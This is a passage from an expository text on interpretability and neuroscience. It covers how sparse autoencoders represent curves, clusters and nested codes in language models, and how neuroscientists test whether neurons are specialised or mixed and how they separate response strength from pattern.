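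Automated interpretation can run into the same problem, because it usually describes a latent from the inputs that activate it most strongly. In the food example, these would all be texts without a country, so they wouldn't show what the lower values mean. Sampling inputs across the latent's full range would expose the difference.

### Curves divided among many latents

Continuous variables such as years or temperatures often lie along a curve that no single direction can describe. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an SAE can represent such a curve. (A manifold is a curved line or surface with few dimensions.) In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents is active at every point, and their values give the position. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve and rarely overlaps with the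 others. Dilution is a mixture of the two, in which many redundant latents overlap.

Compact capture means that the group has no more latents than there are dimensions in the flat space containing the curve, and that these latents rebuild every point on the curve to within a small error. This standard is demanding because latents can't be negative. Two latents can reach only a wedge of a plane, so a circle around the origin needs at least three.

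Bhalla and colleagues first trained TopK SAEs on artificial data made by adding up points from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents were active at a time. The shapes shattered when fewer latents were active and became diluted when more were.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. To test for compact capture, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most of what remained of a curve. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the curve's number of dimensions, which meets their definition of dilution.

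On the curve for years, most SAEs had some latents that were active once every ten years, depending on the last digit, and others that indicated the decade. This is consistent with Levy and Geva's finding that language models encode each digit separately. Because no single latent covers the whole variable, "year" is hard to find by inspecting latents one at a time. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason changing a single latent often steers a model badly, since the change pushes the vector off the curve instead of along it.

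To find latents that belong together, they modelled which ones tend to be active at the same time:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

Each $s_i$ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, $h_i$ accounts for how often latent i is active, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between latents i and j. Latents that jointly capture a curve have positive links, and latents that cover separate stretches of it have negative ones. Grouping latents by the strength of their links recovered the sets for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a set for how uncertain a scientific measurement is, which nobody had looked for.

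In a small test on nine latents for colours, weekdays and temperature, these links separated the three concepts clearly, while the similarity of the latents' dictionary directions did not. The method treats every latent as either on or off, so at best it would group the graded latents for word order without showing that their values matter.

Each weekday latent in these SAEs covers a region around one day. Bhalla and colleagues treat weekdays as a curve, but Gupta and colleagues found that the same model represents the days as seven separate clusters with nothing meaningful between them. If so, one latent per day describes the code well. SAEs produce latents with narrow ranges for years too, so a separate latent for each value is not evidence of a categorical code. The same caution applies to the discrete features that Miao and colleagues found with SAEs in a network for 3D shapes. A better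 test is whether ordinary inputs fall between two latents' regions, as intermediate character counts do in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Clusters that split and latents that miss members

In the example with clusters for cats, dogs and horses, a flat boundary can separate each cluster from the other two, so each animal can have its own ReLU latent. If pictures of another animal formed a fourth cluster in the middle of their triangle, no single ReLU latent could isolate it, but three latents that each exclude a different corner could together isolate it.

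Real categories often need such combinations. Zhang and colleagues tested ten classes of photographs and five star ratings of Yelp reviews. For 13 of the 15 categories, the best ReLU result came from requiring several latents to be active together. For photographs of tench, using five latents raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.77. A single TopK latent gave the best overall result for 12 of the 15, since competition between latents can give a TopK latent a more complicated region.

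Even a category that one latent could isolate may be spread over several. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this with the first letters of words in *A is for Absorption*. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one latent was active on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". This is called feature splitting, and it is more common in SAEs with fewer latents active at a time. It does little harm here, because both latents are easy to recognise and together they cover the whole category.

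Feature absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short". A second latent, which responded to "short", carried the information about its first letter instead. This latent's dictionary direction was about a fifth as aligned as the main latent's with the direction that a linear probe found for "starts with S". But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent was on other S words, so it added roughly the same amount of the probe's direction to the reconstruction. When the researchers took the probe's direction out of the "short" latent, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

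The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" contains both. Two latents, one for each direction, rebuild the vector with values of 1 and 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions rebuilds it equally well with a value of about 1.41. The penalty then drops to about 1.41λ, as long as the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short".

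Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four known features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared in exactly the latents for those two features. They then found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, and no SAE's latents matched linear probes at identifying first letters. All of these features are directional codes, so an SAE can misrepresent even a variable that a linear probe reads easily.

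Zhang and colleagues revisited the same task and questioned whether absorption follows a neat hierarchy. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the main latent for "s" missed 682 words that start with the letter. Of these, 306 activated a latent for the fragment "st", which was also active on fragments such as "estanding" that start with another letter. In almost every case of absorption, the latent that activated instead was also active on words that start with other letters. These results suggest that the SAE's categories overlap with human ones but are not subdivisions of them, and that a word the expected latent misses may activate one that seems to represent something else.

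### What an SAE would do to an onion representation

If an onion code scales the first token by 1 and the second by 0.1, an SAE with one latent per token would give "A B" the values 1 for A and 0.1 for B, and "B A" the reverse. Sorting the active latents by value would recover the order, but treating them as on or off would leave only the set of tokens, as with the ratio code.

Repeated tokens make the latents harder to read. For "A B A", with a third scale of 0.01, the latent for A would have a value of 1.01, which encodes both the first and the third position. Reading that value requires the same peeling procedure as reading the original vector.

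An SAE might never represent the inner layers, because leaving them out adds so little to the reconstruction error. In Csordás and colleagues' toy model, each token is 0.4 times the size of the one before it. If the token vectors are perpendicular and equally long and no token repeats, the first token accounts for 84% of the squared length of a long list, the first two for 97.4% and the first three for 99.6%. The SAEs for Qwen3-8B explained about 77% of the variance, and Bhalla and colleagues accepted anything above 85%. In the toy model, an SAE could reach 77% by representing only the first token, and exceed 85% by representing only the first two.

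The sparsity penalty works in the same direction. For a component of size s on its own, the value that minimises the loss is

$$z=\max\!\left(0,\;s-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

so the SAE drops every layer smaller than λ/2. TopK would also drop the smallest layers first once the list has more distinct tokens than k.

When there are more tokens than dimensions, interference adds to the problem. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.016, so a first token at scale 1 would change the scores of unrelated latents by about 0.016. That is more than the whole signal of a third token at scale 0.01. Subtracting the first token before looking for the next would remove this interference, but a standard encoder computes all its scores in a single pass. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* describes this limitation more generally. Classical sparse coding searches for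 the best values separately for each input, while SAEs replace this search with a fixed encoder, which creates a systematic gap in performance. Matching pursuit, a classical method that repeatedly finds the largest component and subtracts it, would be a more natural choice because it is almost the same procedure as peeling an onion.

A wide SAE could also assign latents to whole lists, much as it divides a curve into stretches. With 30 symbols, there are 27,000 lists of three tokens, so a dictionary with 65,536 entries could have a latent for each one. There are about 20 trillion lists of nine tokens, which is far too many for this approach.

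Hindupur and colleagues cite onion codes as an example of concepts that aren't linearly separable, but they trained their SAEs on clusters, an artificial grammar and photographs, not on an onion code. The graded latents come closest, but the ratio code behind them holds only two tokens of similar size. Csordás and colleagues' 64-unit networks would allow a direct test, because the correct list is always known. A researcher could train an SAE on the final state, change the latent values to replace one token, and check whether the network outputs the new list. If the SAE has lost the inner layers, edits should work for the first tokens and fail for the later ones.

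## How neuroscientists test whether neurons are specialised or mixed

A sparse autoencoder may give a variable its own latent or spread it over many. Neuroscientists similarly ask whether neurons are specialised for one variable or respond to a mixture of several. For example, a neuron that responds to a tone may also respond to the reward the animal expects. A researcher can study a variable by finding the group of neurons specialised for it, but if neurons are mixed, the researcher has to analyse the whole population to learn what a brain area encodes. Tests of whether neurons are specialised or mixed have given conflicting results, even for the same brain area.

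### From firing rates to response profiles

Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, use the example of an animal that hears a tone and then goes left or right depending on its pitch. In some blocks of trials the left side pays more, and in others the right side does. Suppose a neuron fires 4 times per second for low tones and 10 times for high tones when the left pays more, and 8 and 14 times when the right pays more. With p = −1 for low pitch and 1 for high pitch, and c = −1 for left and 1 for right, a linear regression fits the firing rate as

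$$r=\beta_0+\beta_p\,p+\beta_c\,c$$

and gives $\beta_0=9$, $\beta_p=3$ and $\beta_c=2$. The neuron's response profile is (3, 2). Its direction shows how the neuron blends the two variables, and its length shows how strongly the neuron responds to them. A neuron with the profile (3, 0) responds to pitch alone, which neuroscientists call pure selectivity.

A neuron with the profile (3, 2) has linear mixed selectivity. If its last rate were 22 instead of 14, no pair of coefficients would fit all four rates, and the regression would need a third term, pc, with a coefficient of 2. The neuron would then have nonlinear mixed selectivity. If all neurons mix pitch and context linearly, no linear classifier can decode the XOR of the two. Neurons that respond to pc make the XOR decodable, much as a direction for AND does in an artificial network, but a classifier trained to decode pitch in one context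 may then fail in the other.

Kaufman and colleagues describe mixed selectivity as common inside and outside the cortex. In the hippocampus, researchers could still decode an animal's position after discarding all the place cells, the neurons known for encoding position. Neurons in the piriform cortex, which processes smell, also respond to location. It is less clear how often the mixing is nonlinear.

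### Comparing angles with PAIRS

Neurons with mixed selectivity can still form groups. Half the neurons in an area might have profiles near (1, 1) and the other half near (1, −1), so that every neuron is mixed but there are only two kinds. *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making* (Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland, 2014) used the projection angle index of response similarity (PAIRS) to detect such groups. If neurons form groups, each neuron's profile should point in nearly the same direction as the profiles of some other neurons.

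The researcher first reduces the profiles to a few dimensions with principal component analysis. For each neuron, the next step is to find the k profiles closest in angle and average those angles. The median over all neurons is $\theta_{\text{data}}$. Repeating the procedure on random vectors gives $\theta_{\text{random}}$, and the index is

$$\mathrm{PAIRS}=\frac{\theta_{\text{random}}-\theta_{\text{data}}}{\theta_{\text{random}}}$$

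An index near 0 means the profiles are about as spread out as random ones, and an index near 1 means they form tight groups. A negative index means they are spaced more evenly than chance would produce.

For six neurons with two-dimensional profiles and k = 1, random directions give a median angle to the nearest neighbour of about 23.3 degrees. If the neurons point at 0, 5, 10, 90, 95 and 100 degrees, every neuron's nearest neighbour is 5 degrees away, and the index is (23.3 − 5)/23.3, or 0.79. If they point at 10, 33, 95, 160, 230 and 253 degrees, the median angle is 23 degrees and the index is 0.01. With so few neurons, chance alone can produce large values, so the researcher also checks how often random sets give an index at least as far from 0 as the observed one.

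Raposo and colleagues recorded neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats that made decisions based on sights and sounds. They found no evidence that the neurons formed groups and concluded that the population was category-free.

### Random profiles of the right shape

PAIRS compares the data with random vectors that have no preferred direction, but real profiles often have one. Suppose pitch coefficients vary five times as widely as context coefficients, and both follow normal distributions. Half the profiles then lie within 11 degrees of the pitch axis, compared with 45 degrees if the two varied equally. Neighbours are closer together only because the cloud of profiles is long and thin. For a large population like this, the PAIRS index with k = 1 is about 0.54, even though there are no groups.

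In 2019, Hirokawa and colleagues addressed this with elliptical PAIRS (ePAIRS), which draws its random vectors from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the data. The random cloud is then as long and thin as the real one, and the index in the example drops to about 0. Kaufman and colleagues call ePAIRS the more conservative test for detecting non-random mixing, so a positive result from it is better evidence for groups than one from PAIRS. They call PAIRS the more conservative test for concluding that mixing is random, so its negative results are more convincing.

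Matching the covariance also means that ePAIRS can miss some structure. If every neuron responded to the same blend of two variables, all profiles would lie along one line. Random vectors with the same covariance would lie along that line too, so ePAIRS would detect no difference. Whether such a population counts as categorical is partly a matter of definition.

Both tests also lose power as the number of dimensions grows. Kaufman and colleagues recommend also running a power analysis, which estimates how strong the groups would have to be for the tests to detect them.

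### Conflicting results in orbitofrontal cortex

Most of the dispute about frontal cortex concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in value-based choices. Raposo's rat study is often cited in this dispute, although its recordings come from parietal cortex.

In 2018 Blanchard and colleagues argued that the monkey orbitofrontal cortex is category-free. Their monkeys chose between two gambles with varying stakes. One gamble was informative, meaning that the monkey learned the outcome shortly after choosing it. With the other, the monkey learned the outcome only at the end of the trial. The researchers regressed each neuron's activity on the stakes and on informativeness, and found that the coefficients didn't concentrate along the two axes.

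Hirokawa and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in rats that combined sensory evidence with knowledge of which side offered the larger reward. They described each neuron by its responses in 42 conditions and reduced these to 21 dimensions. ePAIRS showed that the profiles were not random. They then used a clustering method and found nine groups, which resembled decision variables such as confidence, reward size and overall value. Neurons that project to the striatum, a region beneath the cortex, came from the value group. This match is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on how the clustering method works.

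*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (Onken, Xie and colleagues, 2019) supported the categorical view in monkeys. Two monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices while the researchers recorded from 1,008 neurons. Each neuron's profile was its average firing rate in each of 9 or 10 trial types, such as "one drop of A against three of B, monkey chooses B". The PAIRS index was 0.67.

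| Study | Animal and area | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raposo and colleagues, 2014 | Rat, posterior parietal cortex | PAIRS | No groups |
| Blanchard and colleagues, 2018 | Monkey, orbitofrontal cortex | Regression on two variables | No groups |
| Hirokawa and colleagues, 2019 | Rat, orbitofrontal cortex | ePAIRS, then clustering | Nine groups |
| Onken and colleagues, 2019 | Monkey, orbitofrontal cortex | Clustering, checked with PAIRS | Groups that match juice values and choices |

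Onken and colleagues suggest that Blanchard's two variables may have been the wrong ones. One group of neurons might encode the stakes of the informative gamble, and another the stakes of the uninformative one. A neuron in the first group might fire at 1 when the informative gamble has low stakes, at 3 when it has high stakes, and at 0 for the uninformative gamble. Its profile for stakes and informativeness is then (0.5, 1), and the corresponding neuron in the second group has (0.5, −1). Neither profile lies on an axis, so both neurons look mixed even though they belong to two distinct groups. This is a possible explanation of Blanchard's result, not a reanalysis of the recordings.

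Distinct groups of neurons also need not each specialise in one variable. Hocker and colleagues (2021) found clear groups in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex of rats that chose between options with different reward sizes and probabilities. They decoded the task variables from each group separately and found that every group carried information about all of them. Kaufman and colleagues suggest running the same check on Hirokawa's nine groups.

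### Clustering methods always return clusters

Onken and colleagues based their main argument on k-means, which divides points into k clusters by assigning each point to the nearest of k centres and moving the centres until they settle. It returns k clusters even when the data contain none. They showed this with 400 artificial neurons whose profiles they scattered evenly over a sphere. No point ended up closer to another cluster than to its own, so the division looked consistent even though it was meaningless.

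A common measure of how well clusters are separated is the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the average over all points summarises the whole division. A high average still doesn't prove that there are clusters. If points are spread evenly along a line and k-means cuts the line in half, the average score is about 0.63, even though there is no gap.

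Onken and colleagues compared their silhouette scores with those of evenly scattered artificial data and of recorded data in which they had shuffled each trial type's responses among neurons. The original recordings looked more clustered than either. But neither comparison can distinguish groups of neurons from a single long, thin cloud, because evenly scattered data has no long axis, and shuffling removes the correlations between trial types that would give a real cloud its shape.

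The same problem affects their PAIRS result. They compared eight principal components of the data, which normally differ in variance, with random vectors that had equal variance in every direction. Each neuron also entered the analysis twice, once for each of two blocks of trials, so a profile's nearest neighbour could be the other profile from the same neuron. This duplication is unlikely to be the main cause of the result, since the index stayed between 0.67 and 0.70 when they used from 2 to 39 neighbours. A test using random vectors with the same covariance as the data, like Hirokawa's, would be stronger evidence.

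To identify what the clusters encode, Onken and colleagues also assigned each neuron to the closest of several candidate variables. They then measured how well this grouping agreed with the clusters, after correcting for chance. Agreement was best with four clusters and two variables, the values of juice A and juice B when chosen. There are twice as many clusters as variables because some neurons fire less as a variable increases. With four variables, the method selected the value of each offer, the value of the chosen juice and which juice the monkey chose, as in earlier work by the same laboratory. The choice of variables was consistent across nine pools of neurons, but the number of groups remains uncertain.

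The earlier work instead compared how well two variables explained each neuron's responses, and looked for a dip in the middle of the distribution of differences. Onken and colleagues show that this test can give both false positives and false negatives. They built an artificial population with one round cluster and one long, curved band. When they placed two variables at opposite ends of the band, a dip appeared even though the band had no gap, because neurons near the middle were closer to the round cluster's variable and dropped out of the comparison. When they placed one variable off-centre in the band and another in the round cluster, the dip vanished even though the two clusters were separate.

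### Groups across the mouse cortex

Studies of different animals, brain areas and tasks are hard to compare. Posani, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026 under a new title) by applying one analysis to 43 regions of the mouse cortex during a single task. The recordings came from the International Brain Laboratory, a research consortium. In its task, mice turn a wheel to move a picture towards the centre of a screen. The picture appears on the left 80% of the time in some blocks of trials, and on the right 80% of the time in others.

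The researchers described each of 13,733 neurons by its sensitivity to eight variables:

- the type of block
- the side and the contrast of the picture
- the mouse's choice and whether it was rewarded
- wheel speed, whisker movement and licking

They let each effect in their regression vary over a trial, then summed it over time to give a profile of eight numbers. They excluded neurons that the regression explained poorly and tested only regions with at least 50 remaining neurons, which left about 20 of the 43 regions.

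In each region, the researchers ran k-means, chose the number of clusters with the highest silhouette score, and compared that score with those of artificial populations. As in ePAIRS, they drew the artificial profiles from a single normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. This control mattered because some of the apparent groups from the visual cortex were still visible when the researchers sorted an artificial population by cluster.

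Only the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the upper-limb part of the primary somatosensory cortex were significantly more clustered than their controls. Even there, the groups didn't correspond to one variable each. In the visual cortex, two groups mainly reflected the type of block, two reflected whisker movement, and one combined side, contrast and choice. Clustering weakened from sensory towards cognitive regions, with a rank correlation of −0.63. The correlation was almost the same (−0.62) when the researchers replaced the regression profiles with average firing rates in 16 conditions.

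Groups reappeared when the researchers pooled neurons from regions that had shown none on their own. The pooled somatomotor regions scored about 7 standard deviations above their controls, and the pooled medial regions scored about 5 above theirs. The whole cortex was also clustered, but the pooled prefrontal regions and the pooled lateral regions were not.

Pooling neurons from different regions can produce groups that no single region contains. If profiles in one region scatter around (3, 0) and those in another around (0, 3), the pooled profiles form two groups. These groups are real, but they reflect differences between regions rather than kinds of neuron within a circuit. Larger pools also make weak groups easier to detect, so pooled scores aren't directly comparable with those of single regions. In the press release *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*,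 from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Posani compares the pattern to maps of voter opinion, which show clear clusters from a distance and a mixture up close.

Whether the neurons in a region appear specialised or mixed depends on where anatomists draw the region's borders. *Mesoscale functional architecture in medial posterior parietal cortex* reports distinct functional modules within part of the mouse parietal cortex. A reviewer noted that the study doesn't address how these modules relate to mixed selectivity.

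The survey doesn't settle the dispute over orbitofrontal cortex either. It found no significant groups in the orbitofrontal region it tested, but its mice made a visual decision for a fixed kind of reward, whereas Hirokawa's rats and Onken's monkeys had to weigh rewards of different sizes. Groups related to value might appear only in tasks where the value of the reward varies.

### Diversity and linear readout

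Posani and colleagues also explain why groups matter for what a population can encode. If all neurons in a group respond identically, they act like one large neuron, so k groups can't span more than k dimensions. For M conditions and k randomly placed groups with spread σ, they derive an upper limit on the population's effective number of dimensions:

$$\mathrm{PR}_{\max}=\frac{M\,k\,(1+\sigma^2)^2}{1+M+k\,(1+\sigma^2)^2}$$

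With 16 conditions and 4 groups of identical neurons (σ = 0), the limit is about 3. If neurons within each group vary with σ = 1, the limit rises to about 7.8. In the recordings, regions with weaker clustering did have more dimensions, and the correlation between the formula's predictions and the measured values was 0.72.

They then tested whether a linear classifier could tell apart two random halves of the conditions. They first merged any conditions that the classifier couldn't distinguish, which left between 5 and 16 per region. In almost every region, the classifier succeeded on more than 90% of the splits. However, success required only 65% accuracy, so many of these splits may be readable but noisy.

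As with the readable XORs in LLaMA-2-13B, some of these combinations may be ones the animal has no use for.

### Variables that create or hide groups

All of these tests depend on which variables the experimenter measured. Suppose two neurons have the profiles (2, 0, 3) and (2, 0, −3) for pitch, context and running speed. If the experiment ignores running speed, both have the profile (2, 0) and look like identical pitch specialists. Measuring too few variables can therefore make a diverse population look specialised. It can also hide groups, since two groups at (1, 1, 3) and (1, 1, −3) merge into one if the third variable is missing.

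Whether a neuron looks mixed also depends on the variables used to describe it. Kaufman and colleagues point out that a neuron may look mixed if a researcher describes it by reward size and reward probability, but pure if the two are combined into the value of an action. Onken and colleagues clustered firing rates by condition, which avoids committing to a list of variables, but the experimenter still chooses the conditions.

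Kaufman and colleagues argue that categories of neurons are interesting only when there are far fewer categories than independent conditions. Adding conditions doesn't always help, because the new ones may not be independent. If a researcher divides the loudness of a sound into ten levels, a neuron responds similarly to neighbouring levels, so the ten levels count as fewer than ten independent conditions, and it is hard to estimate how many.

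Correlations between variables can also distort these tests. If an animal chooses the side of the picture on 90% of trials, side and choice have a correlation of 0.8. A neuron that responds only to side, with a coefficient of 5, gets a coefficient of 4 for choice if the researcher regresses on choice alone. Regressing on both variables can give the correct coefficients, 5 and 0, but it relies on the 10% of trials where side and choice differ to separate them. With few such trials, errors in the two coefficients tend to have opposite signs, which stretches the cloud of profiles along a diagonal. Researchers using PAIRS could mistake this stretch for structure, but a null with the same covariance would show the same stretch.

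### Steps that average into a ramp

A related dispute is whether a single neuron's firing rate changes gradually or jumps during a decision. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, part of the parietal cortex, seem to raise their firing rates gradually. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026) summarises the standard account, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a bound. A gradual rise in firing would then be a graded code for the evidence so far. If the neuron instead jumps between two rates, its code for the decision is closer to categorical.

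Researchers had usually averaged a neuron's firing over many trials, which can make sudden steps look like a gradual ramp. Suppose a neuron jumps from 10 to 30 spikes per second at a random moment within one second, with every moment equally likely. The average rate is 15 after a quarter of a second, 20 after half a second and 30 at the end, which is a straight ramp, even though the neuron never fires at 20 spikes per second on any trial. Plotting single trials doesn't show whether the rate jumped or climbed gradually, because a neuron that fires 20 times per second produces only one spike every 50 milliseconds on average.

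In 2015, Latimer and colleagues fitted two statistical models to the spikes recorded on individual trials. In the first, a hidden firing rate drifted randomly up or down until it reached a bound. In the second, the rate jumped once to a higher or lower level. The second model fitted better for about three-quarters of the neurons that responded to the monkey's choice.

Such a comparison only shows which of the tested models fits better, so a neuron that ramps may still fit a stepping model better than a poor model of ramping. Zoltowski and colleagues tested this in 2019. They first gave both models more realistic spike timing, and the stepping model was still the better fit for more neurons. They then gave the ramping model a baseline firing rate above zero and let its output level off at high rates. The improved ramping model accounted for roughly as many neurons as the stepping model did.

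For many of these neurons, however, the hidden rate in the ramping model fluctuated so strongly that its path resembled a jump. Zoltowski and colleagues concluded that ramping and jumping may be less distinct than their names suggest. Either could produce the ramps originally seen in the averages. Average activation vectors can similarly mislead researchers looking for continuous curves in language models.

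### Specialised units in artificial networks

In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit, remove any of them, and retrain the network under different conditions. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks that neuroscientists give to animals, involving working memory, decisions and categorisation. They measured how much each unit's activity varied between the conditions of each task, which gave each unit a profile of 20 numbers.

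Clustering these profiles revealed groups of units that specialised in particular kinds of processing. The researchers also silenced one group at a time and found that different groups mattered for different tasks, so the evidence for specialisation does not depend on clustering alone. When they trained a network on the tasks one after another, with a technique that protects earlier learning, its units became mixed instead and resembled neurons recorded from prefrontal cortex. The same tasks can therefore produce specialised or mixed units, depending on how the network learns them.

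In 2022, Dubreuil and colleagues applied ePAIRS to recurrent networks, each trained on a single task. Networks that learned simple decisions showed no more grouping of neurons than a single normal distribution would produce. Groups appeared in tasks that required flexibility, such as attending to different features of a stimulus in different contexts. The researchers then replaced the trained connections with random ones drawn from a distribution fitted to them. Networks could still do the simple tasks when that distribution was a single normal, but the flexible tasks required a mixture of several, one for each group. This result shows that the groups matter for the computation, which ePAIRS can't test.

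If the same holds in brains, studies may disagree partly because their tasks required different amounts of flexibility. The mouse survey doesn't fully fit this idea, because its groups appeared in sensory areas rather than in the cognitive areas usually associated with flexibility.

For a transformer's residual stream, the results of these tests also depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, including the learned scales of RMSNorm, the network computes the same function. But the rotation can turn entries that each respond to one variable into entries that respond to several. Rotating the neurons in a feed-forward module would change the computation, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. PAIRS and ePAIRS are therefore more meaningful for those neurons than for entries of the residual stream.

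## How neuroscientists separate response strength from response pattern

PAIRS and ePAIRS compare neurons with one another. To compare stimuli, neuroscientists list the firing rates of all recorded neurons for each stimulus. Each list is a vector, like the activation vector of a network layer. Its direction is the response pattern and its length is the response strength. In one part of the monkey brain, strength carries information of its own, but several variables affect it at once.

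### Familiarity and memorability in inferotemporal cortex

Neuroscientists can identify which image a monkey is looking at from the pattern of responses in its inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. When the same image appears again, the neurons fire less on average, which neuroscientists call repetition suppression. *Single-exposure visual memory judgments are reflected in inferotemporal cortex* (Meyer and Rust, 2018) examines whether the monkey's brain uses this drop in strength to recognise that it has seen the image before. If every neuron's rate fell by the same proportion, say from (20, 10) to (18, 9) for two neurons, the vector of firing rates would keep its direction, and the memory would not interfere with recognising the image.

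Two monkeys looked at each image for 400 milliseconds, then moved their eyes to one of two targets to report whether it was new or familiar. Each image appeared twice, 4.5 seconds to about 5 minutes apart. Across 799 neurons, an immediate repeat lowered the average firing rate by about 11%. With longer delays, the drop shrank and the monkeys' memory faded.

Meyer and Rust then tried to predict the monkeys' forgetting from the recordings. One decoder added up all the spikes and compared the total with a threshold. The other weighted each neuron by how well it distinguished new from familiar images. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match with the monkeys' behaviour, the total scored 83% and the weighted sum 94%. Adding up the spikes of only the 400 most informative neurons scored 91%, so overall response strength predicts forgetting well as long as the decoder leaves out about half of the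 population.

Spike counts are never negative, so the average vectors for new and familiar images differ, and a linear probe can read this kind of strength. The total spike count is a projection onto the direction (1, 1, …, 1).

*Population response magnitude variation in inferotemporal cortex predicts image memorability* (Jaegle, Mehrpour and colleagues, 2019) shows that response strength varies by about 20% between new images, and that more memorable images tend to evoke stronger responses. The recordings came from the same experiment that Meyer and Rust used. To combine neurons from different recording sessions, Meyer and Rust had assumed that all new images evoke equally strong responses. Some images are easier to remember than others, for monkeys as well as people, and a model trained on human memory can score them for memorability. For 707 neurons and 107 images, the correlation between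 this score and the length of the response vector was 0.68, or 0.62 without images of faces or bodies.

The correlation for single images is probably lower. The researchers recorded only about 26 neurons per session, so they matched different images with similar scores across sessions and treated them as one image. This averages out much of what makes an individual image's response unusually strong or weak.

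Jaegle and colleagues found the same relationship in artificial networks trained only to classify objects and scenes. In every layer of the main network, the correlation between vector length and memorability was higher than in a copy with random weights, and it generally increased with depth. The training did not require the networks to represent memorability, so length can track a variable as a by-product of learning another task.

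### Separating familiarity from contrast

Familiarity weakens the response, while memorability strengthens it. Suppose a forgettable image evokes 100 spikes when new and 94 when repeated, and a memorable one evokes 120 and 113. A threshold of 97 spikes would classify the forgettable image correctly but label the memorable one "new" both times. Contrast, the difference between an image's light and dark areas, causes a similar problem and is easier to control in an experiment.

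In *Pinpointing the neural signatures of single-exposure visual recognition memory*, Mehrpour, Meyer and colleagues (2021) trained two monkeys to report whether an image was new or repeated, regardless of its contrast. They showed each of 180 images twice, with equal numbers in four contrast combinations: high both times, low both times, high then low, and low then high. Across the 856 recorded neurons, repetition lowered the average firing rate by 6% and low contrast by 3%. The monkeys rarely mistook low contrast for familiarity, though they often would have if they had relied on total firing. They scored 0.87 on a measure where 1 means that contrast has no effect on their answers.

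The total spike count predicted this behaviour poorly, scoring 0.40 where 1 is a perfect match. Weighting each neuron by how well it distinguished new from repeated images raised the score only to 0.54. Mehrpour and colleagues then built a decoder that starts from the total and removes its overlap with contrast. If c is the list of weights that a linear decoder uses to detect contrast, the new weights are

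$$w=\mathbf{1}-\frac{\langle\mathbf{1},c\rangle}{\lVert c\rVert^2}\,c$$

where **1** is the list of ones that gives the total. The result is perpendicular to c. For two neurons, suppose that high contrast adds 4 to the first neuron's rate and takes 2 from the second's, so that c is (4, −2). The formula gives (0.6, 1.2), which is the same direction as (1, 2).

| Image | Firing rates | Total | First plus twice the second |
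|---|---|---|---|
| New, high contrast | (20, 20) | 40 | 60 |
| New, low contrast | (16, 22) | 38 | 60 |
| Repeated, high contrast | (19, 19) | 38 | 57 |
| Repeated, low contrast | (15, 21) | 36 | 57 |

A total of 38 could come from a new or a familiar image, but the corrected sum depends only on whether the image is new. In the recordings, the contrast weights were 69 degrees from the vector of ones, so the correction rotated the decoder by 21 degrees. The corrected decoder scored 0.88. Mehrpour and colleagues call the signal it decodes sensory referenced suppression.

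Most of the variation in the neurons' responses comes from differences between images. The decoder with individual weights reduced this variation, which made new and repeated images easier to tell apart. In simulations based on the recorded neurons, the same weights also made the decoder's output depend more on contrast, so this decoder, though the most accurate, made different mistakes from the monkeys.

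The correction also depends on contrast and repetition affecting neurons differently. If each scaled all the neurons' responses by a common factor, a new image at low contrast could produce the same vector as a repeated one at high contrast, and no decoder could tell them apart. The signal that best matches behaviour is therefore a directional code, close to overall response strength but not identical to it.

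In the researchers' model of individual neurons, contrast and repetition each multiply the response, so dividing by the effect of contrast would be more natural than subtracting it. Suppose low contrast reduces the response by 10% and repetition reduces it by 20%. A new image then produces a response of 1 at high contrast and 0.9 at low contrast, while a repeated image produces 0.8 and 0.72. Adding 0.1 to the low-contrast responses makes the new images equal but leaves the repeated ones at 0.8 and 0.82. A linear decoder that estimated the contrast effect from new images and subtracted it scored 0.75, which is surprisingly high given that division requires a nonlinear decoder.

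These results don't show that the brain uses these weights. Mehrpour and colleagues calculated them using contrast labels, which the monkeys never received, and how a brain could learn them is an open question. The monkeys had also been trained to ignore contrast, whereas contrast did affect memory in *Higher-contrast images are better remembered during naturalistic encoding* (2024), in which 47 people viewed images freely before a surprise memory test.

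### Memorability in the hippocampus

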